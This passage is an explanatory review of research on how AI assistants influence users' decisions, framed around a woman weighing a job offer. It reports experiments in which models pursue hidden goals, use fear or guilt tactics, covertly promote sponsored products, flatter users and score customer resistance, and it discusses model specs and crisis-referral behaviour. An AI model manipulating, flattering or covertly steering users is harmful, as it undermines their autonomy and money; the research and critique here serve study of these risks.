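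Better examples can partly replace questions. When Saracay and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1-mini's descriptions of items with complete ones, the model's success rate rose from 36% to 46%. A real shopper might not read such long descriptions, though. CoShop also can't measure how many questions people will tolerate, because its simulated shoppers never lose patience. The researchers capped the number of questions at 20, based on earlier estimates of when people give up.

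An assistant can also act on a guess and say what it has assumed. "I've written this as an acceptance, but I can change it if you'd rather ask for more time" takes a few seconds to read and shows the woman that she has a choice. This would fit Anthropic's instruction that Claude should try to address an ambiguous request before asking for clarification. But a model may keep building on its first version after she corrects it. In one experiment by Laban and colleagues, repeating every piece of the instruction at the end raised GPT-4o's score from 59 to 77, compared with 93 when it had the full instruction at the start. They advise people whose conversation has gone wrong to start again with everything in one message.

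For the letter, asking a question is the better choice. The woman knows whether she has decided, and her answer would affect almost every line. She can quickly answer "Are you accepting, or would you like more time?", and the question doesn't assume she has made up her mind.

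## Bringing users to agree or to buy

An assistant that drafts an acceptance letter too early may just have misjudged what the woman with the job offer wants. If it is trying to get her to accept, it could have three different effects. It could convince her that the new job is better. It could lead her to take a job she would otherwise have turned down. Or it could get her to type "yes, you're probably right" because she is tired of the subject, without changing her belief or her choice.

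She might come to believe that the job is better and still stay for her partner's sake. She might also accept without changing her mind about anything, because the letter was ready and the deadline was close. A transcript that ends in "yes" looks much the same in all these cases. To tell them apart, researchers have to measure people's beliefs before and after a conversation, then see whether they will spend money or act as a result.

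### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

Akbulut and colleagues did both in nine experiments with Gemini 3 Pro, covering three subjects in three countries. Of their 10,101 participants, 3,749 were in the United States, 3,590 in Britain and 2,762 in India. Each considered a question about public policy, investment or health supplements, such as whether police should use live facial recognition or how to divide $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one. They rated their view on a 100-point scale, learned more about the subject, and rated it again.

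About a third of the participants turned over cards with arguments favouring one side, instead of talking to an AI. The others exchanged at least five pairs of messages with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of favouring one side. With explicit steering, its instructions also told it to use particular manipulative tactics. With non-explicit steering, its instructions included the goal but no tactics, and told it not to deceive people or make things up. Because the cards were one-sided too, one-sided arguments alone could not explain any advantage Gemini had over them.

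The researchers then tested whether people would act on their views. After the policy conversations, people could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus of about $3 to a campaign group. After the investment conversations, they could ask to see a financial adviser and invest a small bonus in their chosen plan. After the supplement conversations, they could ask to see a health adviser and spend some of their bonus on a trial supply. The researchers had invented the groups, funds and supplements, but people thought they were spending real money.

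| Subject | Strengthened an existing view | Reversed a view | Signed, or asked for an adviser | Gave up or invested money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both kinds of steering beat the cards | Both beat the cards | Both beat the cards | No clear difference |
| Investment | Both beat the cards, and explicit steering did best | Both beat the cards | No clear difference | Both beat the cards |
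| Health | Non-explicit steering did worse than the cards | Explicit steering did best | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Beliefs and actions did not always change together. Talking to Gemini made people more likely to sign a petition but no more likely to donate. In the health experiments, explicit steering reversed more people's preferences but did not make them more willing to pay for the supplement they now preferred.

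The study also measured how often the model used manipulative tactics (propensity) separately from how far it changed what people believed or did (efficacy). It used a model judge to detect eight tactics in the policy conversations, including appeals to guilt or fear and false urgency. The judge flagged at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies with explicit steering and 8.8% with non-explicit steering. The two versions still had about the same effect on people's policy views and actions, so propensity did not reliably predict efficacy.

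People changed their beliefs less in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more where it disparaged other groups or made people doubt their environment. None of the tactics had a clear association with what people did. Gemini may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting, so these correlations don't show that appealing to fear makes Gemini less persuasive. Assigning the tactics at random would settle whether it does.

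The 8.8% may matter more in practice than the 30.3%, because few businesses will tell an assistant to make customers feel guilty, but many will give it a goal without saying how to reach it.

The study can't show how much of Gemini's effect came from having that goal, because no participant talked to a version without it. A conversation may hold people's attention better than cards do, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest that this helped in the investment experiments. The health cards, which claimed to be reviews from a focus group, were unusually persuasive and may have made Gemini look weak by comparison. Results from India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a test of one subject in one country is weak evidence about other subjects or countries.

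### When beliefs move during a conversation

Hidden goals also affected beliefs in the everyday conversations that Shen and colleagues studied, but only when the goals were harmful. The harmful goals included making users depend on the assistant, getting them to reveal private information and steering them toward sponsored products. These goals shifted beliefs by 10.4 points when GPT-4o had a profile of the user's values and personality, barely more than the 9.7 points without one.

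The shifts varied a lot from person to person. Across everyone who talked to an assistant with a hidden goal, the average shift was 5.8 points but the median was 2, so at least half the people moved toward the goal by 2 points or less, or moved away from it. The researchers also measured only what people said they believed, and nobody had to buy anything or hand over data as a result.

Ratings taken only before and after a conversation can't show when someone changed their mind. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) therefore built PersuasionTrace, a system that asks people to rate their belief after every message. GPT-5 argued against whichever side each person leaned toward. Some people discussed general claims such as "Social media are making people stupid", while 106 brought a decision of their own, such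 as whether to leave a job for a less stressful one. GPT-5 moved people's beliefs in both groups.

When the researchers sorted 84 people by how their ratings changed from message to message, 44 had barely changed their ratings. The other 40 ended up, on average, about eleven times as far from their starting ratings as those 44 did. Their ratings changed most during the early messages and then moved partway back. The sorting method would have produced groups even if people varied smoothly, so there may not be two distinct types of person. Rating a belief after every message may also have made people more aware that they were changing their minds.

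The drift back still matters for closure because an assistant that asks people for a decision straight after its best argument may get their answer when they are most convinced. If the woman follows the same pattern, she might say yes after the second message and no after the fourth, though nothing about the job has changed.

### How much persuasion works through information

A large set of political experiments suggests that AI systems persuade people mainly by giving them a lot of information. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations, most of them about British policy. AI moved people's views 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite debaters did. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics as a group and each spent about eight paid hours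 preparing.

The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive they were.

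The researchers had told the AI to persuade by giving information, so the results don't show what it would do if left to choose. People also enjoyed the conversations less when the AI was slowed down, so the number of claims wasn't the only thing that changed. But the number of claims also predicted which humans were more persuasive, which suggests that the number itself matters.

Persuading people with factual claims may not be rational persuasion. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people were hardly more likely to feel lied to when more of the claims were false. They may have weighed each claim but been unable to check it. Or they may have taken the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. Someone persuaded by the number alone has not weighed the reasons, even if every claim is true.

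The effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. That drop may be reassuring about a policy opinion, but it is less so about a job, because the woman may already have moved by the time her enthusiasm fades.

### Getting people to act

Changing minds and getting people to act may call for different methods. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, with 14,779 adults in Britain and real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. After talking to an AI, people who said they were willing to sign had to go to another website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates. The researchers counted only those who completed these steps.

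The AI conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a chat about something unrelated. But the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most did not win the most signatures. Giving information about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Asking people to plan how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and building up from small commitments by 20.6. An AI that could combine all the strategies raised signing most, by 23.7 points.

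The researchers found no correlation, but they compared only 15 versions of the AI in one experiment and eight in the other, so they could easily have missed a moderate one. The lack of a correlation across versions also doesn't show that an individual's beliefs are unrelated to what they do.

A further analysis found that attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signing rose mainly among people who already had. Much of the AI's effect was therefore to get people to act on views they already held. This can help someone who has been meaning to sign for weeks. It also means that if the woman already leaned toward accepting the job, an assistant might get her to accept without giving her any new reason, just by showing her a finished letter and asking, "Shall I send it now?"

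### Buying what the assistant recommends

*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment in which people chose between two products after talking to a shopping assistant that used GPT-4. The researchers told the assistant not to lie and varied which product it promoted. It asked people about their preferences and subtly promoted that product. About 36% of people would have chosen differently if it had promoted the other one.

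Sixty-one percent of the participants noticed that the assistant was trying to influence them. It influenced the choices of both groups, but more strongly among those who had not noticed. Participants spent no money and received neither product, so they had little reason to resist a suggestion.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular eBook readers choose which eBook to receive from a large catalogue. They had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone ignoring the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some people used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to one of five AI models.

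| How the sponsored books were promoted | People who chose one | Accuracy at detecting the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page ranked them higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot persuaded, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot persuaded and hid that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

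The accuracy figure is the share of the books a person named as promoted that really were promoted, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Moving to a chatbot made little difference by itself. Sponsored books became much more popular only when the chatbot argued for them. When the chatbot hid its intent, its persuasion was harder to detect but also less effective.

The warning and labels did not reliably reduce the effect, whereas notices removed most of an assistant's influence in the experiment by Smith and colleagues. This may be because those notices explained the assistant's tactics and harmful aim, while a "Sponsored" label discloses only that somebody paid. The readers also had less to lose from a poor choice of book.

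Salvi and colleagues tested how much people valued their choices by offering them a dollar instead of the book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no reliable difference between the groups. The researchers conclude that the chatbot had generated real conviction. But roughly two-thirds of people preferred the dollar, so many may not have cared much which book they got.

The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and made the offer again. This directly tested whether the push still worked once people knew about the sponsorship. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three groups that the chatbot had tried to persuade, and by 3.2 points where it had only shown sponsored books first. Most people who had kept their book still wanted it.

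### Ordinary assistants rarely close a sale

In both shopping experiments, researchers told the assistant to sell. Without such an instruction, assistants seem to behave more like advisers. In *ChatGPT Can't Sell*, Tannenbaum (2026) searched 279 first replies from older GPT models to people who seemed to want help choosing something, looking for phrases such as "add to cart" and "book a demo". None contained such a phrase, though 63 used words of recommendation. In newer tests, GPT-5.4 used such phrases in none of its answers to requests for recommendations, 0.2% of its answers about prices or comparisons, and 9.5% of its answers to prompts that mentioned buying or booking.

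Counting phrases is a crude way to measure selling. "Most people in your position choose the Lisbon model" would not count as a push to buy, though it could easily lead to a sale. The older search also included requests for things like films, where nobody was buying anything. Tannenbaum works for a company with an interest in this market, and the paper discusses a specialised sales agent's better results. Tannenbaum therefore has a reason to find that ordinary assistants can't sell, but acknowledges these limitations and argues that assistants' reluctance to sell is often good for buyers.

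Tannenbaum (2026) also looked for what buyers did next in a smaller study, *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations*, which examined 67 real exchanges about purchases, mostly hotels and travel. The assistant offered options or places to buy in 52 of them, and never advised anyone to give up or postpone the purchase. Users sent another message about the purchase in only 18. None said they had bought something, decided to buy it, or given up.

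The advice may still have had an effect, because someone who takes a hotel recommendation usually leaves the conversation to book it. In a July 2026 survey that Tannenbaum cites, about 58% of American adults who at least occasionally used AI said they had bought something on a chatbot's recommendation, and almost the same share said a chatbot had put them off a purchase. Survey answers can't show what those people would have done otherwise, but they do show why the absence of a recorded sale is weak evidence that the advice had no effect.

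The studies are compatible. Werner and Salvi and their colleagues show what a model can do when someone wants it to sell. Tannenbaum's figures suggest that models don't usually behave this way, though a shop can change that with one hidden instruction.

Users can also change how models recommend sponsored products. *Just Ask for a Table*, a 2026 study of twelve models, reports that a request of about thirty tokens (a token is a word or part of one) removed the bias in every model's sponsored recommendations, but that this defence does not apply to harmful sponsored products.

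### A system that tracks a customer's resistance

Selling can also involve choosing the right message for each customer. Liss, Desmond and Gil Gallego (2026), in *Dynamic Governance of Multi-LLM Agent Systems for Collaborative Conversational Outcomes*, describe a system for a retirement-planning website whose chatbot tries to get visitors to speak to a financial adviser. The visitors are language models playing six types of customer, and each rates its resistance to the idea from 1 to 5.

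The system learns which of four approaches works best for which visitor. It can invite the visitor to talk to an adviser, offer balanced information to build trust, show how savings grow with compound interest, or suggest questions to ask so that the meeting seems like less of a commitment. If the resistance score stays the same for three or more turns, the system changes its approach or ends the conversation.

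In about 60,000 simulations, the system got 78.1% of simulated visitors to agree to contact an adviser, compared with 46.1% for a chatbot given only a written instruction. Agreement counted only if the visitor's resistance had fallen low enough. Liss and colleagues added this rule because simulated customers easily agree out of politeness, without really changing their minds.

But the system also limits the resistance scores a visitor can give. Once resistance is falling, the visitor cannot report a higher score on its next turn, even if the chatbot says something off-putting. The plain chatbot's visitors were not restricted this way, so the limit may account for part of the system's advantage. No people took part in the test, and Liss and colleagues acknowledge that real visitors are much less predictable and don't report their resistance as a number.

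With simulated grieving visitors, the system did worse than the plain chatbot even by its own measure, getting 65.6% of them to contact an adviser compared with the chatbot's 90.1%. Liss and colleagues think the system imposed a sales technique where sympathy would have been enough.

A larger concern is that a system that scores resistance treats a refusal as something to reduce. In one example, a visitor says, "I'd rather research this myself first." The plain chatbot pushes the adviser again. The system that scores resistance instead offers information about account types and investment strategies, which is a better answer and respects what the visitor said. But it chose that answer because the answer was likely to lower resistance. The score itself would not have penalized a misleading answer that lowered resistance more often.

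The paper recognises that some visitors would do better with a retirement calculator than an adviser, but its main measure still counts them as failures. The measure therefore doesn't distinguish visitors who have good reasons to refuse from those a better pitch would persuade.

### Steering by questions

An assistant can influence a purchase without arguing for anything. In the model by Banchio and colleagues, described in the first section, the assistant only asks questions, and the user keeps picking whichever group of options is better for her on average. She can't see the value of a single option until it is the only one in its group.

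Suppose the woman wants to visit the new city before deciding about the job, and asks an assistant to find her a hotel. There are four. Neither she nor the assistant knows yet how much she would like each one, but the assistant knows what commission each hotel pays.

| Hotel | Area | Value to her, out of 10 | Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Old town | 9 | £10 |
| B | Near the station | 7 | £20 |
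| C | Near the station | 4 | £20 |
| D | Old town | 0 | £10 |

The assistant asks whether she would rather stay in the old town or near the station. The old town hotels average 4.5 and the station hotels 5.5, so she picks the station. The assistant then asks her to choose between B and C, and she takes B. The question about areas was ordinary, but it led her to rule out A, the hotel she would have liked best, because the worst hotel was also in the old town. If the assistant had asked, "Would you like A, or something else?", she would have taken A, since the other three average 3.7.

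Banchio and colleagues prove that no sequence of questions can lead her to an option worth less to her than the average of all the options. The four hotels average 5, so the assistant can't sell her C or D. She also never has a reason to regret an answer, given what she could see. She turned down a group that averaged 4.5 and got a hotel worth 7.

An assistant that doesn't know her tastes can still do well by proposing one hotel at a time. With these commissions, the best policy is to toss a coin to decide whether to offer B or C first. If it offers B, she accepts, because 7 is more than the 4.3 average of the rest. If it offers C, she refuses, because 4 is less than 5.3. The assistant then offers B, and she accepts because 7 is more than the 4.5 average of the two hotels left. Either way she books B and the assistant earns £20.

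The assistant does worst if she would accept only one of the £20 hotels, and only if it came first. The coin picks that hotel half the time, so the assistant earns £15 on average, while one that knew her tastes would earn £20. Whatever her tastes, then, the assistant earns on average at least three-quarters of the best possible commission.

For any set of commissions, the guaranteed share is at least 1/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of options. Following the paper's abstract, this figure was described in the first section as the assistant's loss, but in the proofs it is the share the assistant is sure to keep. This minimum is one third for four options and shrinks as options are added. An assistant will often do much better than its guarantee, as in the hotel example.

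Real users have defences that the model leaves out. The woman could ask which hotels are in the old town, or look at a map. A table would show her all four hotels separately, and she would choose A. Extensions of the model also suggest that such defences matter. If she knows nothing about the hidden options and has no other website to use, the assistant does best by showing her only the option that pays most. If she might leave for another website, hiding options risks losing her, so the assistant has to show more of them.

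Nobody has yet shown how often commercial assistants group options this way. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) studies the choice of questions as a way to influence shoppers, but only with synthetic shoppers. An experiment with people could keep the products and descriptions the same and vary only the order of the questions. If the order changed what people bought, checking the assistant's answers for bias would not detect that influence.

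### When it is legitimate to seek agreement

*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's summary of its own research, describes two assistants that influence a decision about health. One gives people facts that help them make a good decision, and the other uses fear to push them into a harmful one. Hardly anyone would disagree about these examples, but an assistant that uses a bad method to reach a good result is harder to judge.

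Suppose the new job is better for the woman, and the assistant gets her to accept by exaggerating how soon the offer will expire. She might be happier and even grateful. Someone who cares only about results could say the exaggeration did no harm.

An assistant that invents a deadline to get a user to take a job usually can't be sure that the job is better for her, and the deadline does nothing to expose a mistake. It would work just as well if the job were worse. The methods in the shopping experiments also worked regardless of a product's merits: the researchers picked the promoted books at random and could reverse which product the assistant favoured. If the user would have said yes either way, her agreement is no evidence that the job is better. When the assistant gives her its reasons, she has a chance to notice, for example, that the higher salary won't cover the higher rent.

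Even if the assistant is right about the salary and the rent, how much her partner's wishes should count isn't a question of fact that it can look up. She also needs the real reasons later, when circumstances change. If she took the job for its shorter hours and the hours get longer, she knows to reconsider. A false deadline doesn't give her a reason she can check again later.

An assistant may still take a position and appeal to emotion. If someone writes that they have just mixed bleach and ammonia, the assistant should tell them to get out at once, even if the message frightens them. That fear fits the danger, as Noggle's early account requires. Panic about a job offer's deadline would not be fitting if the company would gladly extend it.

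It also isn't enough for every statement to be true. An assistant could give the woman 37 facts in favour of the job, about as many claims as the AI made in each political conversation. She couldn't check them all by Friday, and she might give in because there were so many. If the assistant instead gave her the two or three most important reasons to take the job and the best reason to stay, she could weigh them.

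The more a "yes" commits the user to, the more care an assistant should take before accepting it. For an eBook, it may be enough to say that the shop earns more from this one. For the job, the assistant should make sure the user knows that sending the letter will be hard to undo, and it has no reason to hurry her when she has until Friday. If she says yes, it could ask her why. The salary and her partner's agreement would be good reasons to send the letter, but if she answers "You seem so sure," that is a reason to wait.

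## Following the user's direction and when to push back

Asking the woman why she said yes slows her down a little but leaves the decision with her, which is the point of deference. But the goal, pace and end of a conversation are separate, and an assistant can leave one to the user while taking over another.

In its bedtime messages, Claude accepted what people were working on but tried to end the session for them. Some companion apps follow the user's lead for a whole conversation and resist only when she says goodbye. The recruiter's assistant could work more subtly, letting the woman take as long as she likes and stop whenever she wants, while using every answer to steer her toward accepting the job. She would probably find it patient. People notice when an assistant rushes them or won't let them go, but they can easily miss that it is working toward somebody else's goal.

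Sometimes a user's choices conflict. The woman may want to decide by Friday but spend two evenings comparing flats in the new city. An assistant can't follow both her goal and her pace, but it can point out that Friday is close and ask what she would like to do.

### Obedience and flattery

An assistant can defer to a user and still disagree with her, because deference means leaving her decisions to her rather than simply doing what she says. Suppose she asks for a letter accepting a job offer, and the assistant notices that the contract lets the employer move her to any office in the country. The assistant can tell her so, say that it would ask about this before signing, and write the letter if she still wants it.

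Flattery can pass for deference because both go along with the user. Suppose a user is leaning toward accepting a job, and the assistant calls that a brave choice but would have said the same about turning it down. She learns nothing about the job from the remark, but she may still take it as a second opinion. The flattery can then influence her decision even though the assistant seems to be leaving it to her.

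As with advice to rest, one clear objection is usually enough. But the assistant can rephrase the objection if she misunderstood it, and can mention the clause again just before she sends a letter she can't take back.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI published the latest version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values in situations their instructions don't cover. The new version is built around five values, including human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that the model should also not tell people what it thinks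 they want to hear.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's guidance on two opposite mistakes. One is to follow instructions only literally, or to aim for the user's immediate approval. The other is to decide privately what someone "really" wants. In OpenAI's example, a user might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise this and help the user reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what they will decide "as a decision the user has already made". An assistant that drafts the woman's acceptance before she has decided to accept makes this second mistake.

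Mowshowitz found the new Model Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. A version from October 2025 compares the assistant to a conscientious employee, who may politely push back on a request that seems to go against the user's interests but respects the user's final decision.

The "No other objectives" rule in OpenAI's Model Spec bars the model from pursuing any goal that doesn't follow from its instructions or the Model Spec itself. Forbidden goals include self-preservation, enforcing morality, and generating revenue for OpenAI or other language model providers. In the Model Spec's example, a user on ChatGPT's free plan is curious about upgrading but has a limited budget and mostly needs quick coding hints and help with emails. A good reply compares the plans and says the free one may be enough. Replying "You should definitely upgrade!" breaks the rule. The model can still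 recommend a paid plan if it clearly fits the user's goals and circumstances.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the same rule as a commitment to optimize replies for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Much depends on who decides which time is beneficial, because a company can easily persuade itself that people who stay longer are getting more out of its product. The Model Spec also covers only the model, so it would not apply to product features such as the break reminder with the large "keep chatting" button.

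Under another rule, an assistant that acts for a user must agree with them on which sub-goals it may pursue, what it may spend or change, and when it must stop and ask. If asked to book a business trip to London, for example, the assistant first lists the flights, the hotel, a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit for making the reservations, then asks for corrections. It may not go beyond the agreed scope even when that seems to be in the user's interest. By this standard, a coding assistant that had agreed to fix every bug would have to ask before postponing one.

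OpenAI also warns against making the scope too narrow, because people who have to confirm every trivial step may get used to saying yes automatically. The same point applies to closure in general. A user's agreement means little by the twentieth request for permission, even though asking so often may make the assistant look very deferential.

The October 2026 version relaxes a related rule about limiting side effects, such as sending emails or deleting files, from a fixed rule to a default that users can explicitly override. This gives users more control, but also lets them remove a protection they may later want. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he reports getting the answer from an AI model that it made no practical difference.

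His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what the model should do in difficult cases. The older upgrade example has the same weakness, since the user has more or less said they don't need to pay. A more useful example would show what the model should say to someone who reaches the free plan's limits every week and has never asked about upgrading.

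### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on describing a character than on rules. It tells Claude not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reasoning. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. The constitution also says that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. This test is close to asking whether a push would still work if it were made explicit, but it leaves Claude to judge its own conduct.

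The constitution says that Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend who cares about us is. We go back to such a friend because they add something to our lives, not because we feel compelled to. Claude should not flatter people or try to increase how much they use or rely on it.

Relying on Claude is acceptable when the person would endorse that reliance on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn programming, and Claude can write it for them. If someone comes to Claude for emotional support, it can give that support while also helping them find other people to turn to.

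That test is attractive, but it requires Claude to guess what the person would think on reflection, and OpenAI warns against treating such guesses as decisions. The danger is smaller if Claude uses the guess only to choose what to mention. For example, Claude could ask the woman whether she wants a finished letter or help writing her own, and leave her to decide how much to rely on Claude.

### Motivational interviewing

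Counsellors worked on how to guide people without pushing them long before AI assistants existed. One of the best-known methods is motivational interviewing, which the psychologists William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed to help people change habits such as heavy drinking. The counsellor draws out the client's own reasons for changing instead of arguing for change.

*Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the four tasks of motivational interviewing. The counsellor engages the client, agrees on a focus, evokes the client's motivation and only then makes a plan. Evoking begins with ambivalence. For example, a smoker may want to be able to run with his children but also dread getting through a working day without cigarettes. The counsellor listens to both sides, then encourages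 "change talk", which is anything the client says in favour of changing. Remarks in favour of carrying on as before are called "sustain talk".

Clients usually start by expressing wishes and reasons, such as "I'd like to stop" or "It costs too much", and become ready to commit later. A counsellor who asks for a quit date too early is asking for a decision the client isn't ready to make.

Zhu and colleagues turned these rules into a program that tests AI counsellors by simulating smokers, using 83 profiles drawn from real smokers' conversations with a chatbot. The simulated client won't discuss next steps until it has mentioned at least one reason to quit and one obstacle, and until change talk has clearly outweighed sustain talk over its last ten turns. If the counsellor repeatedly presses for a commitment before then, the client ends the session. The client also reveals nothing new when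 the counsellor asks for three or more kinds of information at once. Because the researchers wrote these reactions themselves, the simulation can't show that pressing too early puts real smokers off, but its rules are precise enough to test whether an assistant follows the method.

In motivational interviewing, a counsellor hopes a smoker will quit and listens more eagerly for remarks that favour quitting. This is defensible because the client has usually come for help with quitting, and because hardly anyone thinks smoking is good for them. Miller and Rollnick advise counsellors to stay neutral when they have no good reason to favour either outcome, as when someone is deciding whether to have children or donate a kidney. The counsellor then explores both sides equally and takes care not to encourage one by accident.

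Miller and a colleague, Gary Rose, reviewed the evidence in 2015 and concluded that going through the pros and cons evenly tends to weaken commitment to change in people who are still ambivalent about it. A counsellor who tries to stay neutral by giving equal time to a smoker's reasons for smoking may therefore help to keep him smoking.

An assistant should stay neutral about the job offer and ask about both cities, since neither staying nor moving is the healthy choice. If it used the method to get the woman to accept, its steering would be hard to detect. It could ask what she would enjoy about the new city, repeat her answers warmly, and never ask what she would miss. She would make all the arguments for moving herself, and might find them more convincing for that reason.

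### When the user asks the assistant to decide

Suppose the woman writes, "I'm exhausted. Just tell me what to do, and I'll do it." The assistant must then either make her decision for her or refuse a direct request.

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested how 25 models handle such requests. The benchmark covers six behaviours that they think support human agency, which they define as a person's capacity to shape their future willingly through action. For each behaviour, GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 user messages and rated their quality. The researchers kept the best 2,000, then picked 500 that differed from one another. Each model answered every message once, and OpenAI's o3 scored each answer out of ten, deducting points for listed faults.

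In the tests of important decisions, the user asks the model to make a major life choice and says they will act on its answer. Models consistently left the decision to the user in early trials, so the researchers added arguments for the model to decide, such as how stressed the user was. With these added, the average score was 39.2%. Anthropic's models averaged 59.5%, Google's 42.5%, Meta's 30.3%, OpenAI's 26.1% and xAI's 17.8%. OpenAI's models ranged from 48.8% for o3 to 2.1% for GPT-4.1-mini. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored this behaviour almost identically to o3, which was the judge, so it is less likely that o3's high score came from favouring itself.

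The typical reply hesitated and then recommended something anyway. This isn't obviously wrong. A patient who asks a doctor "What would you do?" usually deserves an answer, and she can still decide for herself after hearing it. But the assistant knows only what one message has told it, and the user has promised to obey. It could answer the woman, "From what you've said, I'd ask for another week, because you keep coming back to your partner and you haven't settled that yet." This gives her a recommendation, a reason she can reject, and a step she can take by Friday and later reverse.

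The size of the decision matters too. It can be reasonable to let an assistant decide. Someone who asks it to choose between two films has decided that the choice isn't worth her time, and questioning her about it would be tiresome.

Another part of the benchmark tests for the opposite fault. The user holds an odd but harmless value, such as a strong liking for palindromes, and must choose between honouring it and gaining something conventional like money. Models score well if they help on the user's own terms. Anthropic's models were the best at leaving important decisions to users but the worst at this, averaging 25.1% against 42.1% for all models. Caution may explain both results, because a model trained to be careful about users' welfare may be less likely to make a big decision for them and also less likely to help them give up money for a palindrome.

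People disagree about what counts as supporting agency. The researchers asked 468 people to assess 900 of the replies, and o3's scores were closer to the average person's than individual people's scores were to the average of the others. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to treat the results as a score to maximize. The models date from 2025 or earlier. Each test lasts a single turn, so the benchmark can't show whether a model that first declines to decide would give in if the user asked again.

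Anthropic has looked for the same problem in real use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude to classify about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for three ways an assistant might disempower someone: by leading them to false beliefs about reality, to value judgements that aren't really their own, or to actions that don't fit their values. Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in about one conversation in 1,300, for distorted value judgements in one in 2,100, and for distorted actions in one in 6,000. Milder forms appeared in roughly one in 50 to one in 70.

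In many of the worst cases, Claude did what users asked. They wanted it to say whether a partner was manipulative or to write a difficult message word for word, and some seemed to send the message unchanged. A few later regretted sending it and felt that the words had not been theirs. Judging deference only by whether the assistant did what the user asked would miss the problem in these conversations.

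The study measures potential rather than actual harm, because a transcript seldom shows what someone went on to do or what they would have done alone. It also covers only Claude. People rated the potentially disempowering conversations more favourably than others, which is awkward for anyone who trains assistants on users' ratings. Ratings fell below average where there were signs that people had acted on a distorted judgement or a scripted message, but stayed high where people seemed to have adopted false beliefs.

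### When someone at risk declines help

Respecting a refusal is harder when the user's life may be at risk. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a user mentions suicidal thoughts and then turns down outside help. They ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts at one of three levels of severity. Each time the chatbot recommended contacting a person or service, the user declined, up to ten times. The user then changed the subject to medieval history.

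All 17 chatbots recommended outside help at the start, nearly always in their first reply. They differed widely in how long they kept recommending it after being refused. Claude Opus 5.5 persisted through an average of 0.01 refusals, and Gemini 3.7 Flash through 9.94. Eight of the chatbots stopped after the first refusal at least half the time. For all five chatbots tested in two successive versions, the newer version stopped sooner.

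Chatbots that stopped referring the user to help didn't always drop the subject. The four Claude models asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply during this part of the conversation. Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated its advice almost every time but asked about safety in only 0.7% of its replies once the subject had changed. Chatbots that stopped recommending help sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's support.

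There is a strong case for continuing to encourage people to seek help after they refuse. Nepal and colleagues point out that a first refusal is to be expected, and that those with the worst symptoms are often the most reluctant to accept help. A suicidal crisis can pass, and someone who refuses at midnight may be glad the next day that a friend kept encouraging them. A crisis can also distort how people see their lives, which weakens the usual reason for respecting a refusal, that people know their own lives best. If a chatbot accepts the refusal and offers its own support instead, other people may also be less likely to find out about the crisis.

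The case against continuing to encourage someone to call a crisis line is mainly about repetition. Someone who has declined nine times is unlikely to call after the tenth message, and may well close the chat. They may have had a bad experience with a crisis line, or fear that a call will bring the police. Sending the same number again ignores these reasons, and it can feel as if the chatbot is trying to get rid of them. Nobody has yet tested which kind of continued encouragement leads people to seek help.

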